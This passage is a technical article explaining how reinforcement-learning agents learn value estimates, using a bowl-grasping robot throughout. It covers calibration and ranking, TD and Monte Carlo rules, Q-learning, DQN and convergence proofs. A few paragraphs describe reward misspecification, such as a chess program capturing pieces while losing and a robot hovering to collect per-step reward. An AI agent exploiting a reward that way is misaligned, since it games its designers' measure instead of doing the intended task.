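# Learning expected values from real-world reward

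## Reward, expected value and what makes an expectation right

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts without being shown the right answer, receives a number, called a reward, that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward in future. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that handle objects, and language models. Most of these systems keep a running estimate of how much reward they can expect from their current situation. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, call the method for estimating this the most important component of almost every algorithm they cover. An agent that overestimates the reward from a bad choice will keep making it for a while, and one that underestimates the reward from a good choice may never try it. So it matters whether the expectations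 are right, and an expectation can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

### A robot, its reward and its return

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. The control system is the agent. It observes a situation (camera images, the angles of the joints), chooses an action (a movement of the arm or gripper), observes the situation that follows, and repeats this until the attempt ends. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment. That includes most of the robot's body, such as its motors and linkages, and whatever computes the reward.

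The reward is the number the agent receives after an action. Here, a person checks the plate at the end of the attempt and enters 1 if the bowl is on it and 0 if it is not. Every earlier step earns 0. Robots are often trained with only this final reward. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it gives little guidance about which of several hundred movements helped.

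The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Agents often count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward at the tenth step from now is multiplied by about 0.91, and one at the hundredth step by about 0.37. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. The bowl robot's attempts end, so γ can be 1. Its return is then 1 or 0, and a success after 200 steps counts as much as a success after 20.

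### Values belong to a policy

The value of a situation, V(s), is the agent's expected return if it starts in situation s and follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the agent's expected return if it first takes action a in situation s, whether or not the policy would have chosen a, and follows the policy afterwards. An expected return is the average return over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. A value function, or critic, is a learned function that estimates these averages.

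For the bowl robot, V(s) is the probability that the attempt will succeed. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result by starting from forecasting. The paper studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It shows that when an attempt can only succeed or fail, the policy's value function is the running forecast of success with the smallest average squared error.

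The right value changes during an attempt because the situation changes. In a failed attempt that Wu and colleagues plotted, their model's estimate rose when the gripper lifted the bowl, fell when the placement became unstable, and stayed low once the bowl had tipped over. They also prove that correct success probabilities have no predictable drift, meaning that the next value, averaged over what might happen next, equals the present one. If a robot's estimates consistently rise from the start of its attempts to the end, the early ones were too low.

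The right value also changes when the policy does, even in the same situation. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy would propose, and *Facet-0* (2026), a paper on robots for precise assembly work, computes it this way. Suppose that attempts succeed 60% of the time when the robot grasps a bowl from the side and 20% of the time when it grasps from above. A policy that picks each grasp half the time has a value of 0.4, while one that picks the side grasp nine times in ten has a value of 0.56. The action values can also change, because Q(s,a) depends on what the robot does after the grasp. If it learns a steadier way to lower the bowl, both may rise. Sutton and Barto give the example of a golf hole with a penalty of one per stroke. The tee is worth −6 to a player who only putts and −3 to one who uses the driver well.

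An estimate that was right last month can therefore be out of date because the agent has improved. To address this, Wu and colleagues kept retraining the success estimator on the improving policy's own attempts on physical robots. Overall success rates were 8% to 12% higher than when they trained against a fixed estimator with the same amount of data. This supports the point about accuracy only indirectly, because the result is about the policy's success rather than the estimator's accuracy.

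A value is also different from the policy's confidence in its next move. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a two-step example in which the first action determines the outcome and the policy always chooses it correctly. The second action has no effect on the outcome, and the policy picks it at random. At the second step, the probability of the chosen action is 0.5 and the probability of success is 1. Something similar happens when a real robot arm moves without holding anything and it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) use the probabilities of the chosen actions to estimate the chance of success, but they measure how well the two match instead of assuming that they do, and they measure it in simulation.

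### One outcome and a hundred

If the critic outputs 0.8 and the robot then drops the bowl, that doesn't show the critic was wrong, because the robot should still fail one time in five when 0.8 is correct. *Facet-0* notes that when a task ends in either clean success or clean failure, no single outcome equals the mean.

A run of outcomes can be evidence that an expectation is wrong. Suppose the critic outputs 0.8 before each of ten attempts and six succeed. If 0.8 were correct, six or fewer successes would still occur about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence against 0.8. If there were 100 attempts and 60 succeeded, the evidence would be much stronger, because the chance of 60 or fewer successes at a true probability of 0.8 is less than 1 in 100,000. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the policy stays the same, and the second assumption often fails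 for an agent that is still learning.

Expectations of exactly 0 or 1 are an exception, because a single outcome can refute them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several forecasts of solar flares. One of them, from the Korean Space Weather Agency, has an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which can only happen if the agency at least once gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. The same forecast does better than one of the others on the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between forecast and outcome.

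### Error, calibration and ranking

Estimates can be judged on three separate criteria: average error, calibration and ranking. They are calibrated if, among the cases given the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. For example, 80% of the attempts given a 0.8 chance of success should succeed. They rank choices correctly if the action with the higher value gets the higher estimate.

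The critic that outputs 0.8 for 100 attempts of which 60 succeed is miscalibrated by 0.2. It can still rank every choice correctly. Let those 100 attempts be the side grasps, and add 100 grasps from above, of which 20 succeed. The overall success rate, or base rate, is then 40%. Three critics might give these estimates:

| Critic | Side grasp (60% succeed) | Grasp from above (20% succeed) | Calibration gap | Picks the better grasp | Mean squared error |
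|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimistic | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.24 |
| Base rate only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | no, it shows a tie | 0.24 |
| Correct for each grasp | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | yes | 0.20 |

The over-optimistic critic and the base-rate critic have the same average error but opposite faults. The over-optimistic critic gets every value wrong but would still lead the robot to the better grasp. The base-rate critic is perfectly calibrated, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues observe of any predictor that always outputs the average, but it can't help the robot choose because it gives both grasps the same value. The over-optimistic critic is also easier to fix. An engineer can correct it by relabelling 0.8 as 0.6 and 0.4 as 0.2, whereas relabelling the base-rate critic's single constant can't recover the difference between the grasps.

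Even the correct critic has an error of 0.20, because attempts with the same grasp sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and a critic given only the grasp can't predict which will succeed. If its input also showed how the bowl sat in the gripper, its error might be lower. A raw error figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from chance.

In practice, predictions rarely take only a few values, so evaluators sort them into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the success rate there, and average the gaps. The result is called the expected calibration error. The definition of calibration also applies to returns other than 0 and 1. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) write it as f(X) = E[Y | f(X)], where f(X) is the prediction and Y is the outcome, then adapt it to long-run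 returns that nobody has observed in full.

In published robot results, as in the table, a model with lower error can be worse at ranking. Wu and colleagues scored existing reward models on a mix of successful and failed attempts at LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They measured ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every success scores above every failure and near 0 when the scores are unrelated to the outcome. A model called Robometer-4B had a mean squared error of 0.21 and a τ of 0.03. GVL, a method that prompts a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to judge video frames, had a higher error of 0.48 but a better τ of 0.31. Two sizes of a third system, TOPReward, had the same error as each other to two decimals on each of the four groups of tasks, but on one group their τ values were 0.62 and 0.33. These systems estimate progress through a task, so squared error against final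 success is a slightly unfair test of them, but that does not explain why the two measures order them differently.

Kendall's τ in that comparison measures how well a critic ranks attempts, but an agent needs to rank actions. A critic could be excellent at telling doomed attempts from promising ones and still not help the agent choose which grasp to try next. *CalVLA* (2026), which trains robot policies so that their confidence drops in attempts that will fail, notes that ranking failures above successes is different from calibration and doesn't establish that stepping in would help.

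Rough value estimates are often good enough for choosing between actions in one situation. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) observes that in complicated tasks, learned values can put actions in the right order even when their absolute size is hardly accurate. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) uses the gap between two actions' values to explain when this is harmless. If each estimate is off by less than half the gap, the better action still has the higher estimate. Errors that push all the estimates in the same direction do even less harm. Adding 0.2 to every estimate doesn't change their order, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the usual ranking curves don't change under any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts.

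Calibration starts to matter when the agent compares one of the critic's values with a value from another source. Say the robot can hand the bowl to a person, and its designer has judged that option to be worth 0.7. The over-optimistic critic gives the side grasp 0.8, so the robot goes ahead alone and gets 0.6. The agent makes the same kind of comparison when it decides whether to stop, ask for help or take on a task at all. *Calibration*, an article on medical risk models, cites systematic reviews which found that researchers check calibration far less often than ranking.

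### Real and simulated reward

We have taken the reward as given so far, but rewards come from different sources. Real reward is determined by what happened in the world or by the people affected. Examples include a score for whether a bowl is on the plate and a judgment from the person who wanted it there.

Simulated reward takes three forms. A simulator can compute it. In LIBERO, for example, the program checks the coordinates of a simulated bowl. A learned reward model can predict it, for instance from video of a real robot. *DenseReward* (2026) describes such a model and reports a mean absolute error of 0.081 in its predictions of progress, compared with 0.289 and 0.293 for two general-purpose vision-language models. Or a learned model of the world can generate experience by predicting the next situation and its reward, so that the agent learns from steps that never took place.

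A single system can mix real and simulated reward. When Wu and colleagues train a policy on physical robots, the final success or failure of each attempt is real, but the number the policy receives at every step is simulated, because it is their model's prediction. They call that prediction a reward, though in Sutton and Barto's terms it is an estimate of value used as a reward.

Real reward can still be a poor measure of what its designer wanted. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take them even if that meant losing the game. Wu and colleagues had to avoid a similar problem. If a robot earned its predicted chance of success at every step, one that hovered over the bowl for 100 steps at 0.5 would collect 50, while one that finished in 20 steps could collect at most 20. They therefore subtract 1 from each step's reward,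 so the robot loses reward at every step where its predicted chance of success is below 1.

Accurate prediction doesn't fix a reward like that. A critic that estimated the hovering policy's return at 50 would have no error, would be perfectly calibrated and would correctly rank hovering above finishing. More training might improve the chess program's forecast of captured pieces, but the program would still lose. All three tests compare an estimate with the reward the agent received, so they can't show whether that reward matches what the designer intended.

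## How a received reward changes an estimate

An agent improves its value estimate after each outcome by moving it part of the way towards the new evidence. Some learning rules use the return the agent eventually received as that evidence. Others use a later estimate of the return, which is available before the return itself but may be wrong.

### Running averages

Suppose the bowl robot keeps repeating the side grasp, and its estimate for that grasp is the average of the results so far. It doesn't have to store the results. If Qₙ is the average of the first n − 1 rewards and Rₙ is the next reward, Sutton and Barto show that the new average is

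Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + (1/n)(Rₙ − Qₙ)

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After three successes in four attempts, its estimate of the expected reward is 0.75. If the fifth attempt fails, the estimate becomes 0.75 + (1/5)(0 − 0.75) = 0.60, which matches three successes in five. To make this update when a new reward arrives, the robot has to store only the old average and the number of attempts.

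Nearly all value-learning rules have the same form:

new estimate = old estimate + α(target − old estimate)

The target is the number the estimate moves towards, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error. The step size, α, is the fraction of the error the agent corrects. Even a correct estimate moves after every attempt. If the grasp succeeds 80% of the time and the estimate is 0.8, the error is +0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure. These errors cancel only on average, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.

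### The step size

With α = 1/n, the steps shrink, and after 1,000 attempts a single result can move the estimate by at most 0.001. This works well if the success rate is fixed, but a robot's success rate changes as it learns. Suppose the rate was 0.5 for the first 100 attempts and then jumped to 0.7. Twenty attempts later, the estimate would be about 0.53 with α = 1/n and about 0.68 with a constant α of 0.1.

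A constant step size works because it gives older results less weight. A reward from k attempts ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ. With α = 0.1, the latest result counts for 10% of the estimate and the one ten attempts before it for about 3.5%. The initial guess fades in the same way, but still has a weight of about 35% after ten attempts. Sutton and Barto used this in a set of test problems where the true values averaged 0. They started every estimate at +5, so each action the agent tried gave less reward than estimated, and the agent went on to try the others.

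The drawback is that the estimate never settles. If the rewards are independent and their variance is fixed, the variance of the estimate is the reward variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights:

α²[1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = α/(2 − α)

A grasp that succeeds 70% of the time has a reward variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With α = 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 0.011 and its standard deviation is about 0.105. The estimate therefore fluctuates between 0.6 and 0.8 much of the time. It is as noisy as a plain average of 19 attempts, even if the robot has made 10,000. If a second grasp succeeds 60% of the time and the robot updates both estimates equally often, the worse grasp will have the higher estimate roughly a quarter of the time.

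A smaller α reduces the noise but slows learning. At α = 0.01 the standard deviation falls to about 0.03, but the estimate needs 69 attempts to cover half the distance to a new success rate, compared with about seven at α = 0.1. *Temporal Differences*, a textbook section on these averages, points out that no step size can both guarantee convergence to the average and keep adapting when the world changes. It suggests a compromise, αₖ = (r + 1)/(r + k) for the kth result. With r = 9, the eleventh result gets a weight of 0.5, as much as the previous ten combined. Later results still count for more than earlier ones, but the steps eventually become very small.

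### Waiting for the outcome or using the next estimate

So far each attempt has been one choice followed by one reward. In a full attempt the reward comes only after many movements, and the robot needs a value for every situation along the way.

Monte Carlo learning uses the return itself as the target. The agent finishes the attempt, works out the return G that followed each situation s it visited, and replaces each old value:

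V(s) ← V(s) + α(G − V(s))

The agent can't update any estimate until the attempt ends. This is a problem if attempts are very long, and it makes this version of the method unusable if they never end.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. The value of a situation equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. So after a single step, which brings reward r and leads to situation s′, the agent can use that sum as its target:

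V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

This rule is called TD(0), and the bracket is the TD error. The target contains another estimate, V(s′), so the agent is bootstrapping. Arthur Samuel's draughts program did something similar in 1959. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) named the approach, presented it as a general way to learn predictions, and gave the first proof that a version of it converges. In one of its examples, a forecaster on Monday gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. TD learning raises the forecast made on days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, whereas a conventional method has to wait for Saturday's outcome.

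A two-step attempt gives a numerical example of the difference. Situation A (the gripper has closed on the bowl) always leads to situation B (the bowl is over the plate), with no reward on the way. The attempt then ends with a reward of 1 or 0. Let γ = 1, α = 0.1, V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 0.8.

| | A, Monte Carlo | A, TD(0) | B, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
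| After a success | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| After a failure | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Under TD(0), A rises from 0.5 to 0.53 even when the robot drops the bowl. The robot updates A on arriving at B, when its only evidence is B's old estimate of 0.8, so A becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53. The failure then lowers only B, to 0.72. This becomes the target for A on the next visit, and A moves to 0.549. If the first attempt had succeeded, the target would have been 0.82 and A would have moved to 0.559, so the first result makes a difference of only 0.01 to A after two visits.

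TD(0)'s update to A doesn't depend on luck after B, which can be an advantage. If 0.8 is the correct value for B, Monte Carlo learning raises A by 0.05 four times in five and lowers it by 0.05 once in five. The average change is +0.03, exactly what TD(0) gives every time. Sutton makes the same point with a board game in which a player moves from a new position to one that loses 90% of the time, and then happens to win. Monte Carlo learning would treat the new position as a winning one, while TD learning would treat it as a bad one, which it probably is.

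The argument depends on B's estimate being about right. If attempts from B actually succeed only 30% of the time, Monte Carlo learning lowers A's estimate by 0.02 on average, but TD(0) still raises it by 0.03. A's estimate will stay wrong until enough outcomes have corrected B's.

TD(0) also relies on B's description to include everything that affects what happens next. In Sutton's counterexample, a bad position usually leads to defeat but always leads to victory when the player reached it from the new position. For the robot, a firm grip at A might make success at B much more likely without showing in the camera image. B's value would then be an average over firm and loose grips, and TD(0) would give A that average however firm the grip was. Monte Carlo learning avoids this problem because it connects A directly to what followed it.

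When data are scarce, Monte Carlo learning and TD(0) can give very different estimates. Sutton and Barto consider eight recorded attempts. One goes from A to B and fails. The other seven start at B, and six of them succeed. Both rules, applied to these records until the estimates stop changing, give B a value of 0.75. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 0, because the only attempt from A failed. TD(0) gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and attempts from B usually succeed. Monte Carlo learning fits the recorded return from A exactly, but TD(0) should predict new attempts better if the chance of success from B doesn't depend on how the attempt reached B.

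### Between one step and the whole attempt

With TD(0), it can take many attempts for a reward to affect the estimates for early situations. Suppose an attempt takes 200 steps, every estimate starts at 0 and the robot passes through the same situations each time. The first success changes only the estimate for the last situation before the reward. The second changes the estimates for the last two, and the estimate for the first situation doesn't change until the 200th success.

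An n-step return shortens the delay by using n actual rewards before it uses an estimate:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here sₙ is the situation n steps later. If the attempt ends sooner, the target is the observed return. With n = 10, the first success changes the last ten values, and the starting value first changes after 20 successes instead of 200. However, the agent has to wait ten steps before each update, and chance events in all ten steps affect the target. With n = 1 the rule is TD(0), and with n at least the length of the attempt it is Monte Carlo learning. Sutton and Barto compared many values of n on a simulated random walk along 19 positions, and intermediate values gave the lowest error over the first ten walks.

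An agent learning from stored attempts can also process each attempt backwards, so that each situation's target already reflects how the attempt ended. Sutton recommends this for learning from an existing database, though it doesn't allow the agent to learn during an attempt.

TD(λ), also from Sutton's paper, avoids choosing one n by taking a weighted average of all the n-step returns. For λ between 0 and 1, the one-step return has weight 1 − λ, the two-step return has weight (1 − λ)λ, and so on. The full return gets the remaining weight. The method reduces to TD(0) at λ = 0 and matches Monte Carlo learning at λ = 1. The match with Monte Carlo learning is exact if the agent doesn't update its estimates until the attempt is over.

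In practice, the agent updates its estimates step by step instead of waiting for all those returns. It can do this because a Monte Carlo error is the sum of the TD errors along the way (with γ = 1 and the estimates held fixed). In Sutton and Barto's example of a drive home, the driver's successive predictions of the total journey time are 30, 40, 35, 40 and 43 minutes, and the journey takes 43. The changes are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0, which add up to 13, the error in the original prediction. The agent can apply each change to earlier situations as soon as it occurs.

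To do this, the agent keeps a number for each situation, called an eligibility trace, which rises by 1 at each visit and is then multiplied by γλ at each step. When a TD error occurs, the agent changes every value by α × error × trace. In the bowl example with λ = 0.5, A still moves to 0.53 on arrival at B. If the attempt then succeeds, the TD error at B is +0.2 and A's trace is 0.5, so A gains another 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 and ends at 0.54. If it fails, the error is −0.8 and A ends at 0.49. A failure now lowers A, but by less than under Monte Carlo learning.

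Sutton tested several values of λ on a random walk with five positions between two exits, where the correct values are known. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the methods went through each set repeatedly until their estimates stopped changing, λ = 0 had the lowest error. When they went through each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because with λ = 0, one pass was too few to carry the results back to earlier positions. In both experiments, λ = 1 had the highest error. A random walk suits TD learning unusually well because the current position contains everything relevant to the future.

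### Learning the values of actions

V(s) alone doesn't indicate which grasp to choose, unless the agent can predict where each grasp will lead. An agent can avoid that by learning Q(s,a) directly. The Sarsa rule takes its name from the sequence it uses: situation, action, reward, next situation, next action. Rummery and Niranjan introduced it in 1994, and its target is

r + γQ(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually chooses next. Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), uses the highest-valued next action instead, whether or not the agent takes it:

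r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

In the short memoir *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls that Sutton gave him some papers at a conference in 1987. He looked for a theory to explain them and found a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a way of calculating the best policy when the rules of the environment are fully known. He then devised methods for an agent that has to discover those rules by acting, and Q-learning was the simplest of them. Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof that Q-learning converges in 1992.

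Suppose the robot must next choose between the side grasp (0.6) and the grasp from above (0.2), and it picks each half the time. With no immediate reward and γ = 1, the Sarsa target is 0.6 on some attempts and 0.2 on others, averaging 0.4. A variant called Expected Sarsa uses this average as the target, which removes the noise caused by the random choice of grasp. The Q-learning target is always 0.6, which is right for a robot that will choose the side grasp from now on but too high for one that will keep picking at random. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates also tends to make the target too high, even for a robot that always picks the grasp with the highest estimate.

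Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa in a simulated grid where the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and the agent moves randomly 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning finds the correct values for the shortest route, but the agent's random moves sometimes take it off the edge. Sarsa includes the random moves in its values and learns a longer, safer route, so the agent gets more reward during training. If the agent gradually stopped exploring, both rules would lead it to the shortest route.

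The rules differ in when the agent can apply them and what has to be true for the estimates to be useful:

| Rule | Earliest update | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | After each reward | A success rate that stays the same |
| Monte Carlo | When the attempt ends | Attempts that end |
| TD(0) | After one step | A full description of the situation and a reasonable next estimate |
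| n-step TD | After n steps, or at the end | The same as TD(0), but less dependent on the later estimate |
| TD(λ) | After every step | The same as TD(0), with less dependence as λ approaches 1 |
| Sarsa | Once the agent has chosen its next action | The conditions for TD(0), and next actions that come from the policy it is valuing |
| Q-learning | After one step | The conditions for TD(0), and continued trials of every action |

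### Replacing the table with a neural network

A and B can each have an entry in a table, but a robot's camera may never produce the same image twice. Most modern agents use a neural network instead. This is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes the image as input and outputs a value. To learn, the agent adjusts the weights:

w ← w + α(target − V(s,w))∇V(s,w)

The last term, the gradient, measures how much each weight affects the output, so weights that affect it more also change more. The rest of the rule is the same as before, and it can use any of the targets above.

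An update for one image also changes the network's output for others, which lets the agent apply what it learned from one bowl to a bowl it hasn't seen. But it also makes bootstrapping less stable. Suppose the network treats A and B as so similar that raising A by 0.03 also raises B by 0.03. The TD target for A then rises by the same amount, so the gap between A and its target stays at 0.3. Outcomes from B would eventually pull both estimates back, but if the agent updates A much more often than B, the values could rise a lot before then.

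DQN, a program that DeepMind researchers described in 2015, learned to play Atari video games from screen images by Q-learning. It used two techniques to reduce such instability. The first was a target network, a copy of the agent's network that the agent uses only to calculate targets. The agent keeps the copy fixed for a set number of updates, then replaces its weights with the current ones. In the example, B's value in the copy would stay at 0.8 while the agent moved A's value towards it. The target can still be wrong, but it no longer shifts with every update.

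The second technique, experience replay, stores past steps in a memory, each recorded as a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The agent trains on records drawn at random, 32 at a time in DQN. It can learn from the same step many times, and successive updates no longer come from nearly identical moments of one game. Replay suits Q-learning because the target doesn't depend on which action the old policy took next. Sarsa's target does, so old records would pull its estimates towards the value of a policy the agent no longer follows. The rewards in a replay memory are ones the agent actually received, but the situations are those its earlier policies led to.

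DQN's developers tested every combination of the two techniques on five games. According to Sutton and Barto, each alone improved play significantly, and the two together improved it dramatically. The developers also simplified the rewards to +1 when the score rose, −1 when it fell and 0 otherwise, so that the same settings would work for every game. DQN's values didn't predict the game score, because a gain of 10 points and a gain of 1,000 gave the same reward.

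### Predicting a distribution and taking its mean

A value network usually outputs a single number, and the agent trains it to reduce the squared difference from the target. It can instead divide the range of possible values into bins and output a probability for each. *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on critics for training language models, gives the value as the mean of those probabilities:

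V(s) = Σ pᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the centre of bin i and pᵢ its probability. With bins at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, the value is 0.75.

To train the network, the agent turns the target into probabilities qᵢ over the same bins and reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which is lowest when the network's predicted probabilities pᵢ match qᵢ. If the targets vary from attempt to attempt, the best fixed prediction is the average of their distributions.

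The two-hot method divides a target between the two nearest bins. A target of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.8 on the bin at 0.75 and 0.2 on the bin at 1, which keeps the mean at 0.8. HL-Gauss spreads the target over several bins in a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is one bin width, the same target has a mean of only about 0.755, because the bins stop at 1 and cut off the upper part of the curve. If the bins continued to 1.5, the mean would be 0.80. Setting the range too tightly can therefore make a critic underestimate the value of its best situations.

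A third method, C51, uses 51 bins to approximate the distribution of returns. It can distinguish an equal chance of 0 or 1 from a guaranteed return of 0.5, although both have the same mean. Two-hot and HL-Gauss don't capture that difference when their target is a bootstrapped average, because the spread across bins then comes mostly from how the method encodes a single number.

There is good but limited evidence that bins help. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested them on Atari games. HL-Gauss did better than two-hot, and when the researchers added noise to the rewards in recorded data, its performance fell more slowly than that of a network trained on squared error. But when they varied the randomness of the games themselves, HL-Gauss beat squared error only in games without randomness. This is a reason for caution with robots, because the same motor command rarely has exactly the same effect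 twice. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that all three methods help networks keep learning late in training, when many become less able to learn from new data, but that nobody yet knows which method suits which learning algorithm.

### Advantage

Many agents adjust their policy directly instead of always picking the action with the highest value. For this they need to know whether an action was better than what they would normally have done. The advantage measures the difference:

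Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

When the robot picks each grasp half the time, the side grasp has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and the grasp from above has −0.2. The agent makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once the robot picks the side grasp nine times in ten, that grasp's advantage falls to 0.6 − 0.56 = +0.04, though it succeeds as often as before.

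Subtracting a baseline such as V(s) doesn't change the average direction of the policy update, but it can remove a lot of noise. Sutton and Barto demonstrated this on a simulated ten-way choice with average rewards of around 4. Without a baseline, nearly every reward was positive and raised the probability of the action the agent had just tried, even if that action was one of the worst. The agent learned much more slowly than one that subtracted its average reward so far.

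An agent can estimate advantage without a separate Q function, because the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s) equals the advantage on average if V is correct. Some errors in V also cancel. If every value is 0.2 too high and γ = 1, the excess in V(s′) cancels the excess in V(s). On the last step of an attempt, the target is the final reward alone, so the excess in V(s) remains and the estimated advantage is 0.2 too low. The agent may then become less likely to repeat a good final movement.

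## What proofs guarantee about learned values

Each of these update rules moves an estimate towards a target, but the target may be wrong. Mathematicians have proved that, under some conditions, the estimates still converge to the correct values. The strongest guarantees apply to agents that keep a separate table entry for each combination of situation and action. The guarantees are weaker when one set of weights produces many values, and some combinations of methods can make the estimates grow without limit.

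### Q-learning with a table

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q\*, the action values of the best possible policy. They do so with probability 1, which leaves out only freak sequences such as a fair coin landing heads forever. The theorem has five conditions:

- The world has a finite number of situations and actions, and fixed probabilities determine what follows each action.
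- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The agent stores its estimates in a table.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- For each entry in the table, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number: Σαᵢ = ∞ and Σαᵢ² < ∞.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. If they shrink faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, their sum is finite and the agent can't fully correct a bad start. For a simple average of rewards, the initial guess would always keep at least half its weight. A constant step size of 0.1 fails because its squares add up to infinity, so the estimate keeps fluctuating, like the grasp estimate that moved between 0.6 and 0.8.

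### Why the errors shrink

Suppose an engineer knew every probability and could update the whole table at once:

new Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

In this formula, called the Bellman update, r(s,a) is the average reward and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. If the corresponding entries of two tables differ by at most 1, their highest values in any next situation also differ by at most 1, and so do the averages of those values. The update multiplies these averages by γ and adds the same reward for both tables, so the new tables differ by at most γ.

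An update is a contraction if it always brings two tables closer together by a fixed factor. Wang (2026) uses this property in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* to show that Q\* is the only set of values the update leaves unchanged. Every update of the whole table therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Cutting the largest error to a tenth can take 22 updates with γ = 0.9 and 230 with γ = 0.99.

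A learning agent sees only one next situation at a time, so its target is noisy. The target is still correct on average, given the current table, and shrinking step sizes gradually average out the noise.

Watkins and Dayan proved their theorem differently, using an imaginary card game that replays steps of the agent's experience, each recorded on a card in a deck. The agent's current table contains exactly the best values for that game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real world, so the table approaches Q\*. They also note that an agent that reuses the same cards forever finds the best values for its sample of experience, which may differ from those for the world. Experience replay has the same limit, because repeating a record adds no new evidence.

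When γ = 1, as it is for the bowl robot, the update no longer shrinks the error at every step. Watkins and Dayan sketch how to extend the proof to this case when every attempt is certain to end.

### What the conditions mean for an agent in the world

The theorem requires infinitely many trials, which no robot can complete. It guarantees that the estimates eventually converge to the correct values, but gives no limit on the error after 1,000 attempts. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that infinitely many trials is a strong requirement, but argue that when outcomes are random, no method could be sure of finding the best policy with a weaker one. Some actions also make further trials impossible, such as a grasp that breaks the robot's gripper.

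The proofs also require the environment to stay the same. Wear on the gripper changes the chance of success, as does a second robot learning at the same table. The robot's own improvement doesn't break this condition, because Q\* depends on the best policy, not the one the robot is using. For the same reason, the robot can learn from steps taken under another policy, in any order. Sarsa's values depend on how the robot explores, so a convergence proof has to specify the exploration in more detail, as Singh et al. note.

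Recent proofs are closer to how engineers use Q-learning. Early proofs assumed that the step size for each entry shrinks according to how often the agent has tried that action, whereas most programs use one schedule for the whole table. Several later proofs dropped these counts but assumed that the exploring policy stays fixed. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) also drops the counts, but it lets the exploring policy change as the estimates change and proves a bound on how fast the error falls. If the step size shrinks as 1/t^0.8, the bound on the expected square of the largest error falls at nearly 1/t^0.6, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 46 times as many steps. The proof still assumes that an agent acting at random could get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover environments where the agent can do permanent damage.

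Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, checked a convergence proof for Q-learning line by line with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This version also does not use visit counts, though it assumes a fixed exploring policy. Zhang argues that this checking is worthwhile because hand-written proofs in the field are easy to get wrong. In one case, according to a published erratum, a major result in a peer-reviewed paper was entirely wrong.

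### Linear approximation under the agent's own policy

A linear critic describes each situation by a few numbers, called features, and multiplies each by a weight:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

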